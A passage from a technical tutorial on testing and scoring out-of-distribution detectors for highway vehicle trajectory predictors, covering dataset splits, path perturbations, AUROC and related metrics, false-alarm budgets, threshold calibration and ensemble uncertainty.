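Defining novelty by speed range is also complicated because speed correlates with vehicle type. Speeds in highD peak at about 80 km/h, typical of lorries, and 120 km/h, typical of cars. Holding out everything below 90 km/h would remove most of the lorries, so the detector might respond to vehicle length instead of speed. The cutoff also gives opposite labels to nearly identical scenes at 89 and 91 km/h. Excluding speeds near the cutoff avoids this, but makes the remaining novel scenes easier to separate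 from the familiar ones.

### Testing on another dataset

Researchers can also train on one dataset and treat another as novel. This comes closer to deploying a predictor somewhere new, where many things differ at once. But the detector may learn to recognise the camera and the tracking noise instead of the traffic.

Small position errors become large when software calculates acceleration from them. Suppose each recorded position $x_t$ has an independent random error with standard deviation $\sigma$, and positions are $\Delta t$ apart. The calculated acceleration and the standard deviation of its error are

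$$a_t=\frac{x_{t+1}-2x_t+x_{t-1}}{\Delta t^2},\qquad \sigma_a=\frac{\sqrt{6}\,\sigma}{\Delta t^2}$$

At ten positions per second, a position error of 5 cm produces an acceleration error of 12 m/s², which is more than full braking, while an error of 0.5 cm produces 1.2 m/s². A detector could tell datasets with these two error levels apart by the roughness of their tracks, even if all the drivers behaved identically. Real tracking errors persist over several frames, which reduces the effect, but smoothing only one dataset would still leave a clear difference.

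Even with perfect tracking, NGSIM and highD would be easy to separate. No NGSIM vehicle averages more than 75 km/h, although the speed limit was 105 km/h. A rule that flags every vehicle with an average speed above 75 km/h would flag most of highD as novel, with no false alarms on NGSIM. NGSIM vehicles also change lanes more than four times as often as those in highD, and 3% of them are lorries, against about a fifth in highD. De Candido's classifier for telling the two datasets apart may have relied partly on these differences.

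A developer can reduce recording differences between the two datasets by converting both to the same number of positions per second, smoothing them with the same filter and adding noise to the cleaner one. To check for remaining differences, the developer can compare the detector's scores for cars from both datasets that hold their lane at similar speeds, with similar gaps around them. If the second dataset still gets much higher scores, the detector is probably responding to the recording method. Similar scores are less conclusive, since the detector could be using noise that appears only during lane changes.

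### Testing on another road or country

Holding out one road from a dataset keeps the recording method the same. *Energy-based Potential Games for Joint Motion Forecasting and Control* (2023) did this with exiD to test how well predictors generalise. It selected scenes with four vehicles, at least one of which changed lanes. The 35,398 test samples came from location 0, and the 255,337 training and validation samples came from other locations.

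Such a split tests whether a detector notices a new road layout, but the held-out site may not differ much from the training sites. Tactics2D's *exiD (LevelX)*, an analysis by the makers of a driving simulator, found that each vehicle type has a similar speed profile at all seven sites, and describes the dataset's scenarios as largely homogeneous. A detector that raises few alarms on a held-out motorway entry may be right, because the predictor may have already learned the layout from other entries. The developer should check whether the predictor's error rises there before counting the lack of alarms as missed detections.

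The detector can also recognise the road by its coordinates, because each exiD site has its own coordinate system. On one axis, location 0 runs from −558 m to −22 m, while location 6 runs from −225 m to −137 m. Any track below −225 m would therefore be new to a model trained only on location 6, even if the driving is ordinary. Expressing positions relative to the target car and its lane removes this clue.

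A test in another country adds differences in driving habits and traffic rules, but it often changes the recording method too. The *dora dataset* contains drone recordings of highway entries and exits in Austria and Italy. The drone flew at 300 m in Austria and 120 m in Italy, so with the same camera an Austrian pixel would cover 2.5 times as much road in each direction. The Italian section is a little over 200 m long, so a car at 108 km/h crosses it in about 7 s, which is too short for 3 s of history and a 5 s forecast. Testing in another country also doesn't guarantee difficult scenes, as the small loss between Germany and Hong Kong showed. The Shifts and Argoverse tests also hold out places, but mainly for city driving.

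### Perturbing recorded paths

A developer can instead alter the familiar scenes themselves. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, which Guo and Su published in March 2026, uses small changes to the paths of other vehicles:

1. Take a recorded scene and a predictor trained on similar ones.
2. Shift points on a vehicle's observed track by at most 1 m each. Lanes are about 3.5 m wide, so the shift is meant to keep the vehicle in its lane.
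3. Keep its speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) within three standard deviations of their averages in the training data.
4. Run the predictor on the altered scene and compare its error with the error on the original.

On NGSIM, an average shift of 0.46 m raised the ADE of GRIP++, a predictor that represents vehicles and their interactions as a graph, from 0.73 m to 1.82 m. An average shift of 0.44 m raised the ADE of a second predictor, FQA, from 0.81 m to 2.05 m. Across both predictors and three datasets, two of them from cities, ADE rose by 142% to 153%. The similar results on such different roads suggest that the increase depends more on how the method chooses its shifts than on the traffic.

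The absolute errors should be treated with caution. Guo and colleagues' earlier paper reported that the same predictor's ADE on NGSIM rose by 81%, from 4.35 m before perturbation to 7.89 m after. It also reported an RMSE of 1.23 m for the unaltered scenes, although an RMSE cannot be lower than the ADE of the same forecasts. The 2026 paper does not explain why its errors are so much lower.

The paths stay realistic largely because of the third step. If a predictor receives a position every 0.2 s, moving a single position by 0.46 m changes the calculated acceleration by 2 × 0.46 / 0.2² = 23 m/s², more than any ordinary car can manage. If the car instead drifts out by 0.46 m and back in a smooth curve over 3 s, the acceleration changes by only about 1 m/s². Limits calculated from clean training data would rule out the sudden jump and allow the drift. Tracking errors in raw NGSIM data widen the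 spread of accelerations, so limits of three standard deviations may allow physically impossible movements. Some unaltered NGSIM tracks may also contain errors as large as the shifts.

The method follows an attack on trajectory predictors that Zhang and colleagues published in 2022. An attacker of this kind looks for the shift $\delta$ that does the most damage:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathrm{ADE}\big(f(X+\delta),\,Y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\delta_t\rVert\le 1\ \text{m for every } t$$

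Here $X$ is the observed track, $f$ is the predictor and $Y$ is the path the car then took. The limits on speed, acceleration and jerk also apply. A driver swerving around a pothole doesn't know the predictor's weaknesses, so an ordinary deviation of the same size would probably harm the prediction less. Neither paper compares the shifts with random ones of equal size.

Guo and Su reply that their perturbations reproduce the visible effects of real hazards, such as sensor failures, snow-covered roads, unfamiliar pedestrian behaviour and emergency vehicles cutting in, rather than adding artificial noise. They argue that small shifts are the most dangerous because they are the hardest to detect, whereas larger ones would make vehicles leave their lanes and be trivial to detect.

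The reply is convincing for some sensor faults, which can displace a track by half a metre while the car drives normally. It is weaker for the other hazards, because an emergency vehicle that cuts in moves sideways by a whole lane, and snow changes the speeds and gaps of all the traffic at once. The papers also do not compare any perturbed track with a recording of a real hazard. In the earlier paper, the shift affects only the observed track, so the car appears to deviate and then continues on its unshifted path.

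The choice of scenes also favours detectors that track prediction errors. Because the perturbations are designed to raise the error, the test set contains few novel scenes that the predictor handles well, such as the quiet six-lane highway described earlier. A developer can still use perturbed scenes to test resistance to tampering and to measure detection delay, since the exact start of each change is known. To support broader claims, the developer should add random shifts of the same size and some recordings of drivers avoiding real obstacles to the test set.

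### Staging or simulating abnormal driving

Only staged or simulated driving can supply wrong-way drivers and skids on demand. Wiederer and colleagues chose simulation because staging such manoeuvres on a real road would endanger the drivers. They defined 11 kinds of abnormal driving, including tailgating, skidding, pushing another car aside and wrong-way driving, and recorded each three times. Experts labelled the 33 abnormal sequences frame by frame. The training set contains 80 of the 113 normal sequences, and the test set contains the other 33 along with the abnormal ones.

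MAAD tests whether a detector can separate abnormal from normal driving, which is not quite the same as separating novel from familiar driving. In one sequence labelled normal, a car staggers in its lane. This movement is rare in the training data, so an OOD detector would be right to flag it, but the alarm would count as false under MAAD's labels. The original data also lacked lane information, which makes it hard to tell a wrong-way driver from an ordinary one. Chakraborty, Ji and colleagues (2023) had to add the permitted lanes themselves for *Structural Attention-Based Recurrent Variational Autoencoder for Highway Vehicle Anomaly Detection*.

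The test set has only 66 sequences. Cutting them into overlapping 1.5 s windows gives about 3,100 samples, but these are far from independent. If a detector catches all three recordings of one kind of manoeuvre, its true detection rate for that kind could still be as low as 37%, since a detector with that rate would catch all three about 5% of the time. If it catches all 33 abnormal sequences, its true rate overall could still be as low as 91%. Chakraborty and colleagues also chose their settings on a fifth of the test data and then reported results on all of it, which tends to inflate the scores somewhat.

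Simulated drivers also differ from real ones. People steering a car in a game are in no danger, and two cars on an empty road do not produce the chain of reactions that follows a swerve in dense traffic. MAAD uses the same simulator for its normal and abnormal sequences, but a developer who trains on highD and tests on simulated wrong-way driving is again comparing two datasets. The detector may be responding to differences between simulated and recorded data instead of to the wrong-way driving. Adding normal simulated driving to the test set would show whether this is happening.

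### A worked split of exiD

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a monitor recognises an unfamiliar ramp layout. exiD is suitable because location 0, with its two successive merges, differs from the others in a way that one can state in advance. Its files run from 00 to 92, which makes 93, although the dataset's description gives 92 recordings. The developer could divide them as follows:

| Purpose | Locations | Recordings |
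|---|---|---|
| Train the predictor and detector | 2–6 | 32 |
| Set the alarm threshold | 2–6 | 11 |
| Test on familiar layouts | 2–6 | 11 |
| Compare designs on an unfamiliar layout | 1 | 20 |
| Final test on another unfamiliar layout | 0 | 19 |

Locations 2 to 6 each contribute recordings to the first three rows. The developer uses location 1 to choose between detectors, and opens the location 0 recordings only once the design is fixed. The developer must also train the predictor from scratch on the 32 training recordings, because location 0 would not be novel to a ready-made model trained on all of exiD.

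The most common mistake is to cut the recordings into short windows and then split the windows at random between training and test sets. A vehicle that is in view for 13.6 s appears in 29 windows if each window lasts 8 s and a new one starts every 0.2 s. Neighbouring windows share all but 0.2 s of driving. If 80% of windows go to training, the chance that all 29 land in the same set is $0.8^{29}+0.2^{29}$, or about 0.2%. Almost every vehicle would therefore be in both sets, and the familiar test scenes would look more familiar than new traffic would. Assigning whole vehicles to one set is not enough, because a target car in the test set may still be a neighbour in a training window.

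The developer should therefore assign each whole recording to one side of the split before cutting any windows. exiD restarts its track numbers in each recording, so track 17 in one file and track 17 in the next are different vehicles. The track numbers also don't show when the same vehicle passes the drone twice, such as when a commuter returns in the evening. Each recording's metadata give the weekday and starting hour but not the date. Putting all recordings from one site and weekday on the same side makes a vehicle less likely to appear on both sides, though it may change the counts in the table by a few. A car that passes on two different weekdays could still appear on both.

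If there is only one recording, the developer can split it by time and discard a stretch in the middle. exiD's files list the first and last frame of every track, so it is easy to find the longest time any vehicle stays in view. If that is 40 s, a gap of at least 40 s between the two parts ensures that no vehicle appears in both, unless it leaves and comes back.

The last step is to label the scenes at location 0. The developer can use the lane maps to mark as novel only the scenes in which the target car is merging or has to respond to the two merges. Labelling the whole site as novel would be wrong, because most cars there drive past the ramps in the left lane, much as they would anywhere else. Left-lane scenes in light traffic then serve as a control. If the detector scores them as high as the novel scenes, it has probably learned to recognise the site. The developer should also store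 the predictor's error for every scene, to separate missed alarms where the forecast was bad from missed alarms where the scene was novel but easy to predict.

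## Scoring a detector and setting its alarm threshold

A detector gives every scene an OOD score, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. Most papers report how well the scores separate novel scenes from familiar ones. A developer also needs to know how many false alarms a vehicle will raise per hour of driving, and whether the correct alarms come early enough to help.

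### AUROC and FPR@95 on ten scenes

The scores below are invented, and the labels assume a predictor trained on ordinary motorway traffic.

| Scene | Label | OOD score |
|---|---|---|
| Work vehicle stopped in a live lane | OOD | 0.95 |
| Wrong-way driver | OOD | 0.90 |
| Traffic diverted onto the opposite carriageway | OOD | 0.80 |
| Hard cut-in in dense traffic | In-distribution | 0.75 |
| Car swerving around debris | OOD | 0.70 |
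| Merge from a short ramp | In-distribution | 0.50 |
| Queue braking sharply | In-distribution | 0.40 |
| Lorry reversing on the hard shoulder | OOD | 0.35 |
| Lane change in light traffic | In-distribution | 0.20 |
| Steady car-following | In-distribution | 0.10 |

AUROC is the probability that a random OOD scene scores higher than a random in-distribution scene. To calculate it, compare every OOD score $s_i$ with every in-distribution score $s_j$ and count the pairs in the right order, with ties counting half:

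$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\frac{1}{n_{\text{OOD}}\,n_{\text{ID}}}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\mathbf{1}[s_i>s_j]$$

The five OOD scenes and five familiar ones form 25 pairs. The top three OOD scenes each outscore all five familiar ones, the swerving car outscores four, and the lorry outscores two. The OOD scene scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.84.

FPR@95 is the share of in-distribution scenes wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95% of OOD scenes. With five OOD scenes, that means catching all of them, so the threshold has to drop to 0.35. Three of the five in-distribution scenes then trigger an alarm, giving an FPR@95 of 60%. Without the lorry in the test set, FPR@95 would be 20% and the AUROC 0.95. Because one scene can change the results this much, results from different test sets are hard to compare.

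Some papers swap the two classes. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) measures the share of OOD images that a detector accepts as familiar when it accepts 95% of the in-distribution ones. In the example, that share is 40%, because a detector with a threshold just above 0.75 misses the swerving car and the lorry.

AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones that nobody would use. In *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles*, Farid, Veer and colleagues (2022) compared several detectors of harmful forecast errors. Their own detector had an AUROC of 0.946, and one based on a statistical test had 0.932. At the thresholds they picked as best, their detector wrongly flagged 8.4% of harmless cases and the statistical test 18.5%, although the test missed slightly fewer harmful ones.

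An average score over different kinds of scene can also mislead. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on nine kinds of fault in a simulated spacecraft landing. The detector with the best average AUROC, 0.874, scored 0.636 on faults that occurred only when the lander fired its main engine, and no other detector scored higher on those faults. Developers of highway monitors should report results separately for wrong-way drivers, stopped vehicles and unfamiliar ramps.

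### Area under the precision-recall curve

Precision, the share of alarms that are true, depends on how rare OOD scenes are, while AUROC and FPR@95 do not. As the threshold falls, recall (the share of OOD scenes caught) rises and precision tends to fall. Researchers plot precision against recall and usually calculate the area under the curve (AUPRC) as average precision, which is the mean of the precision values obtained by setting the threshold at each OOD scene's score.

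In the example, the five precisions are 1, 1, 1, 4/5 and 5/8, so the average precision is 0.885. If the test set contained 100 copies of each familiar scene, the AUROC and FPR@95 would not change, but the average precision would fall to 0.61. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to measures for image analysis, gives a more extreme case with an AUROC of 0.95 and an average precision of 0.32.

Many researchers conclude that AUPRC is the better measure for rare events. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, rejected this. If $\pi$ is the share of OOD scenes in the test set and $t$ is the score of a random OOD scene, then

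$$\mathrm{AUROC}=1-\mathbb{E}_t[\mathrm{FPR}(t)],\qquad \mathrm{AUPRC}=1-(1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}_t\!\left[\frac{\mathrm{FPR}(t)}{P(s>t)}\right]$$

Here $\mathrm{FPR}(t)$ is the share of in-distribution scenes that score above $t$, and $P(s>t)$ is the share of all scenes that do. Few scenes score above a high $t$, so dividing by $P(s>t)$ gives more weight to mistakes at the top of the ranking. In the example, ranking the swerving car above the cut-in would raise both AUROC and average precision by 0.04. Ranking the lorry above the braking queue would also raise AUROC by 0.04, but average precision by only 0.018.

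That is the wrong emphasis for a monitor if missing a novel scene is worse than raising a false alarm, because the scenes it misses are the OOD scenes with low scores. *Resolving power* (2023) adds that precision-recall curves are imprecise when samples are small and one class is rare. The precision at the threshold the vehicle will use, calculated with a realistic share of novel scenes, is usually more informative.

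### Detection delay and mean time to false alarm

None of these measures depends on when the alarm comes during a scene. Suppose a wrong-way driver is in view for 10 s. A detector that flags the first 5 s and one that flags the last 5 s catch the same number of seconds, but only the first detector gives the planner time to react.

Detection delay is the time between the start of an OOD scene and the alarm. Mean time to false alarm (MTFA) is the average time a monitor runs on in-distribution traffic before it raises an alarm. If the scene starts at time $\nu$ and the alarm comes at time $\tau$,

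$$\text{mean delay}=\mathbb{E}[\tau-\nu\mid\tau\ge\nu],\qquad \mathrm{MTFA}=\mathbb{E}_\infty[\tau]$$

where the subscript $\infty$ means that no OOD scene ever starts. Some papers, including the one by Guo and colleagues, use a stricter version of the delay: the worst average over all possible starting times and all the traffic that came before.

A lower threshold shortens the delay but causes more false alarms, so a detector has to be judged on both. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* reports a delay of 17.5 time steps at an MTFA of about 2, but gives no unit for the MTFA. The monitor would be useless if it raised a false alarm every two steps, but one every two hours might be acceptable. At ten steps per second, the delay would be 1.75 s, which is most of the 1.9 s that an ego vehicle travelling at 130 km/h had before it needed to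 begin full braking in the earlier example of the stationary work vehicle.

When a detector never raises an alarm in a scene, Mittag and colleagues record a delay lasting until the end of the run, a little over 330 steps in their tests, so the average delay depends partly on the length of the run. The share of OOD events caught within a deadline, such as 1 s, is easier to interpret.

They also found that scores can drift when nothing unusual is happening. One detector seemed to separate faulty from normal stretches well, but its AUROC fell to 0.54 when they compared scores from the same time steps of faulty and normal runs. Scores could drift the same way on a highway, where a car's track grows as long as the car stays in view.

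| Measure | What it tells a developer | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | How well the scores rank novel scenes above familiar ones | Results at the chosen threshold, rarity, timing |
| FPR@95 | The share of familiar scenes flagged when the monitor catches nearly all novel ones | Rarity, timing, results at stricter thresholds |
| AUPRC | How precise the alarms are, given the test set's mix of scenes | The mix on real roads, timing |
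| Detection delay | How late the alarm comes | False alarms |
| MTFA | How long a vehicle can drive in familiar traffic before a false alarm | Whether the monitor detects anything at all |

### The base-rate problem

Consider a monitor that makes one judgement per second and has an FPR@95 of 0.24, the figure that Guo and Su report on NGSIM for a detector that tracks prediction errors. Suppose that one second in 10,000 is truly novel. In an hour of driving, the monitor raises

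$$3{,}600\times 0.9999\times 0.24\approx 864\ \text{false alarms}\quad\text{and}\quad 3{,}600\times 0.0001\times 0.95\approx 0.34\ \text{true ones}$$

Roughly one alarm in 2,500 is true, even though the detector's AUROC is 0.93. Bayes' theorem gives the same result for any share $\pi$ of novel seconds:

$$P(\text{novel}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}}{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}+(1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}}$$

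where TPR is the share of novel seconds that the monitor catches. Raising it from 95% to 100% would hardly help. For half the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 24% to about 0.01%.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through the same problem for computer security. In his example, a small network produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from attacks. Even if a detector caught all 20 and wrongly flagged only one normal record in 100,000, a third of its alarms would be false. Axelsson expected security staff to start ignoring a system with many false alarms, whereas a vehicle's planner would respond to every one, in ways the passengers would notice.

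Consecutive seconds of driving are similar, so alarms come in runs, whereas the highway example treats each second as independent. If a run of false alarms lasts 20 s on average, the 864 flagged seconds in each hour form 43 runs, or one every 83 s. The vehicle still spends 24% of its time under a false alarm. Novel seconds also cluster. If each novel event lasts 10 s, one occurs every 28 hours, along with about 1,200 runs of false alarms.

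The other assumptions could make the result too high or too low. The OOD scenes behind the 0.24 false-alarm rate are slightly shifted vehicle tracks. A developer who only needs to detect more obvious events, such as wrong-way driving, might be able to set a higher threshold and get fewer false alarms. But the rate is for one target vehicle at a time, and a monitor that checked eight neighbours, with independent errors, would raise at least one false alarm in 89% of seconds. The share of novel seconds is also a guess, and it depends on where the developer draws the line between rare and familiar.

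*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) avoids the problem of correlated seconds by counting events. It uses recorded city driving to compare monitors that warn when a vehicle's planned path would lead to a collision. The paper's own monitor caught 34% to 54% of collision episodes, depending on the planner, at one false-alarm event every two minutes, and 71% to 84% at one every 30 seconds.

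### Setting a false-alarm budget

The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what the vehicle does in response to an alarm. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) contrasts Auto GCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, with lift doors. Unnecessary interventions by Auto GCAS disrupt the mission, so they must be very rare. A lift door that reopens for no reason does little harm, since people can almost always take the stairs.

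For a highway monitor, let $r$ be the number of novel events per hour and $d$ the share that the monitor catches in time. Let $B$ be the average harm that the response prevents in each of those events, and $C$ the cost of responding to a false alarm. The response does more good than harm only if the number of false alarms per hour, $f$, satisfies

$$f<\frac{d\,r\,B}{C}$$

The table uses one novel event every 28 hours, as above, and assumes that the monitor catches 80% of such events in time. The harms and costs are invented values in arbitrary units.

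| Response | Harm prevented, *B* | Cost of a false alarm, *C* | Break-even false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly longer gap | 20 | 0.01 | 58 an hour |
| Driving 30 km/h slower | 50 | 1 | 1.4 an hour |
| Stopping on the motorway | 60 | 50 | One every 29 hours |

The monitor does no net good at the break-even rate, so the allowed rate of false events should be well below it. The 43 false events an hour in the earlier example would be just about acceptable if the vehicle only increased its distance from the vehicle ahead, but they would be more than 1,000 times too many if it stopped, because stopping on a motorway can itself cause a crash. A vehicle with several possible responses can use a different threshold for each.

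Calculations like this can rule out a monitor that looks good by other measures. *RESCUE* (2026) calculated break-even rates for monitors that interrupt robots when a task seems to be going wrong. In one test, a monitor caught 88% of failures, but often late. To break even, it could interrupt at most 1% of successful attempts. It interrupted 7.25%, so using it was worse than never intervening.

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, separately report the danger that a monitor removes (safety gain), the danger that remains (residual hazard) and the performance lost to the monitor's interventions (availability cost). This avoids assigning a value to harm, but someone still has to decide how much lost performance is acceptable. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* applied these scores to a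 vision system for landing aircraft. Three monitors together removed about half the sources of error, with an availability cost of about 0.3.

### Calibrating the threshold

Once there is a budget, the developer can set the threshold using normal traffic alone:

1. Collect normal traffic that neither the predictor nor the detector has trained on, from the same sensors and kinds of road that the vehicle will use.
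2. Run the monitor over continuous stretches of it, and merge alarms that are a few seconds apart into one event.
3. Raise the threshold until the number of events per hour is within the budget.
4. Measure the false-alarm rate again on a second set of normal traffic.

The last step matters because a threshold usually performs better on the data used to choose it than on new data. *RESCUE* set its robot monitor's threshold for a false-alarm rate of 5%, but the rate on new data was 7.25%.

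Confirming a low false-alarm rate takes many hours of driving. By the rule for rare events given earlier, three hours without a false alarm show, with 95% confidence, a rate of at most one an hour. Showing a rate of at most one every 29 hours takes 87 such hours. The 11 exiD recordings set aside for the threshold in the earlier split last about two hours. A developer can get many more vehicle-hours by treating each passing car as the ego vehicle, but cars in the same recording share much of the same traffic. Each car is also in view only briefly, so the recordings cannot show how a monitor that accumulates evidence behaves over an hour. Drone data may be enough to set a threshold for lengthening the gap, but setting a threshold for stopping requires long drives from a vehicle fleet.

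The threshold holds only for the conditions in which the developer set it. Suppose the monitor makes one independent judgement per second, scores in normal traffic follow a bell curve, and the threshold allows one false alarm an hour. If a new camera makes tracks noisier and raises every score by one standard deviation, the monitor will raise about 25 false alarms an hour. A retrained predictor can shift the scores in either direction. If they fall, the monitor will raise fewer false alarms but miss more novel scenes, without any outward sign.

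A change of road is more difficult, because the extra alarms may be correct. If a vehicle moves to a region whose ramps were not in its predictor's training data, a developer could stop the alarms by recalibrating on local traffic, but this would not train the predictor on those ramps. The developer should first check the forecast errors there. Resetting the threshold is reasonable if the errors are as low as before; otherwise, the predictor needs more training first.

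### Scoring by effect on the plan

All the measures so far count every missed scene equally, but some misses have no consequences. In the first section's examples, a wrong forecast about a car 45 m ahead led to a collision, while the same error about a car 150 m behind made no difference. A developer can weight each scene by how much the wrong forecast harmed the plan. Let $J(a,y)$ be the cost of plan $a$, including collisions, hard braking and lost time, when the other vehicles take paths $y$. If the planner chose $\hat{a}$ using the forecast but would have chosen $a^*$ had it known $y$, the weight is

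$$w=J(\hat{a},y)-J(a^*,y)$$

The developer then divides the total weight of the missed scenes by the total weight of all OOD scenes. With a threshold of 0.60, the detector in the ten-scene example misses only the lorry, one of the five OOD scenes, so its unweighted miss rate is 20%. If the lorry stays on the hard shoulder and the plan would have been the same anyway, the lorry's weight is zero and so is the weighted miss rate. If the lorry backs into the ego vehicle's lane, its weight might equal the combined weight of the other four scenes, and the weighted miss rate would be 50%.

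Farid and colleagues built a detector on a similar idea. At each planning step, it samples possible futures from the predictor and calculates the cost of the ego vehicle's plan in each. It raises an alarm if the actual cost is higher than nearly all the sampled ones. They tested it on 2,568 short stretches of simulated city driving and judged by eye which contained a harmful forecast error. Their detector reached an AUROC of 0.946, compared with 0.693 for one that flagged any unlikely movement, harmful or not. However, only 3.5% of the stretches contained a harmful error, so at its best threshold only about 28% of their detector's alarms would be true.

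They also derived a threshold mathematically, without calibration data, to keep the miss rate below 5%, but the measured rate was 13.9%. The proof defined a failure as a cost in the top 5% of the predicted costs. The people labelling the data used a broader definition of harm, so the guarantee didn't cover every case they labelled harmful.

Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024), in *Not All Errors Are Made Equal*, found a more basic problem. The method flagged all 96 of their simulated scenarios in which other drivers behaved differently from those in the predictor's training data. Their explanation is that the method compares the actual cost with the cost expected from the predictor's forecasts, and those expectations are wrong nearly everywhere in unfamiliar traffic, which is where an OOD monitor has to work.

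Their alternative is regret, which compares the executed plan with the best one in hindsight. The weight $w$ above is a simple form of it. However, plain cost differences can be hard to compare across scenes. In one of their scenarios, the predictor predicted that a stopped truck would drive off and the ego vehicle hit it, for a regret of 11.4. In another, the ego vehicle only swerved too aggressively at an intersection, for a regret of 11.7. Nakamura and colleagues therefore convert each plan's cost into the probability that the planner would choose it given what the other agents actually did. They then subtract the executed plan's probability from the highest one. With this measure, the collision scored 0.56 and the swerve 0.34.

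Only 35% of the 20 scenarios with the highest ADE were also among those with the highest regret. Some had a large ADE because the predictor kept forecasting a lane change by a distant car. ADE is therefore a poor guide to which prediction errors matter. Regret can be calculated only after the event, so it can be used to score a test set but not to raise alarms. Tracking errors can distort it, and the calculation assumes that other drivers would have done the same whatever the ego vehicle did. That assumption is doubtful in dense traffic, where a car braking hard affects the cars behind it.

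The weights also depend on the planner. In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) paired several predictors with two planners in 50 simulated scenes. When the planner considered only each car's most probable path, driving scored 0.697 out of 1 with both simple motion rules and the best trained predictor. When the planner prepared for several possible paths, the simple rules led to the lowest score, 0.748, compared with 0.850 for the best trained predictor. A developer who changes the planner therefore has to recalculate the weights, even if the predictor and the detector stay the same.

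A low weight can also be due to luck, because the same wrong forecast could have caused a crash if the ego vehicle had been elsewhere on the road. Developers can reduce this effect by replaying each scene with the ego vehicle in several positions and averaging the weights. They should still report the unweighted miss rate, which shows how often the detector fails to recognise a novel scene regardless of the ego vehicle's position.

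## Detection from the prediction model's own uncertainty and features

The predictor is a convenient source of OOD scores because it already processes every scene. A developer can compare the predictions of several trained copies, check whether the predictor's internal representation of a scene resembles those from training, or test how well it explains what a car has just done. Its output probabilities are not enough on their own because they can stay high in unfamiliar traffic.

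### Why confidence stays high on unfamiliar input

The toy classifier described earlier gave a lane-change probability of 99.97% to a driver who was only swerving around debris. Larger networks can fail in the same way. Many consist of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Far from the training data, such a network behaves linearly, so a more extreme input usually raises the probability of the manoeuvre that is already most probable. *Predicting Lane Change Decision Making with Compact Support* (Huang and Barbu, 2021) cites a proof that ReLU networks are almost always highly confident far from their training data.

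Dividing by a total can also hide novelty. Kılınç, Kleikamp and Viti (2026), in *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty*, predict lane changes on highD with a method that makes this easy to see. One version of their model learns how common an observation $o$ is among drivers about to make each manoeuvre $m$, then applies Bayes' rule:

$$P(m\mid o)=\frac{p(o\mid m)\,P(m)}{\sum_{m'}p(o\mid m')\,P(m')}$$

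If the three manoeuvres are equally common, and an odd observation has a density of $10^{-12}$ among drivers about to change left and $10^{-15}$ among the others, the model gives a left change a probability of 99.8%, even though nothing like the observation occurred in training. The observation's overall density is tiny, which indicates novelty, but it is the denominator in the probability calculation, so the division removes that information. A developer could keep the denominator as an OOD score. This kind of model can also average over missing measurements, so a neighbour hidden behind a lorry need not make the scene look unfamiliar.

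### Disagreement between trained models

A deep ensemble is a group of predictors trained separately on the same data. Where the data determine the answer, the members should agree. Elsewhere their forecasts depend more on their random starting points and may differ. To turn this into a score, a developer does the following:

1. Train $M$ copies of the predictor from different random starting points.
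2. Run all of them on the current scene and average their forecasts.
3. Calculate the entropy $H$ of the average forecast, which measures its total uncertainty.
4. Subtract the average entropy of the individual forecasts, which is the aleatoric part.

The remainder is the epistemic part:

$$\underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}}=\underbrace{H\!\left[\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_m(y\mid x)\right]}_{\text{total}}-\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H\big[p_m(y\mid x)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}},\qquad H[p]=-\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

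The table applies this to the lorry and roadworks scenes from the first section, with invented probabilities for keeping the lane, changing left and changing right.

| Scene | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car closing on a lorry | 50/50/0% | 50/50/0% | 50/50/0% | 1.00 bit | 1.00 bit | 0 |
| Unfamiliar roadworks | 98/1/1% | 1/98/1% | 1/1/98% | 1.58 bits | 0.16 bits | 1.42 bits |

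The lorry scene had the higher total in the earlier calculation with variances because variance grows with the distance between possible positions. Entropy avoids this problem. Li, Li and colleagues (2024) illustrate the difference in *Unravelling uncertainty in trajectory prediction using a non-parametric approach* with a driver who may go left or right. The choice is equally uncertain at a fork and at a T-junction, but the variance is larger at the T-junction because the roads diverge more sharply.

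A trajectory predictor outputs a continuous distribution over positions, whose entropy usually has no exact formula. Distelzweig and colleagues therefore draw $N$ sample positions $y_1,\dots,y_N$ from the members' average forecast $\bar p$ and estimate the total as

$$\hat H=-\frac{\log\bar p(y_1\mid x)+\dots+\log\bar p(y_N\mid x)}{N}$$

They estimate the aleatoric part in the same way from each member's own samples.

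Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units during training, and Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing this during the drive. Each pass through the network then gives a slightly different forecast, and the passes take the place of the ensemble members. On highD, Chugh and Dorn compared an ensemble of five networks with 20 dropout passes in which 15% to 20% of units were switched off at each stage.

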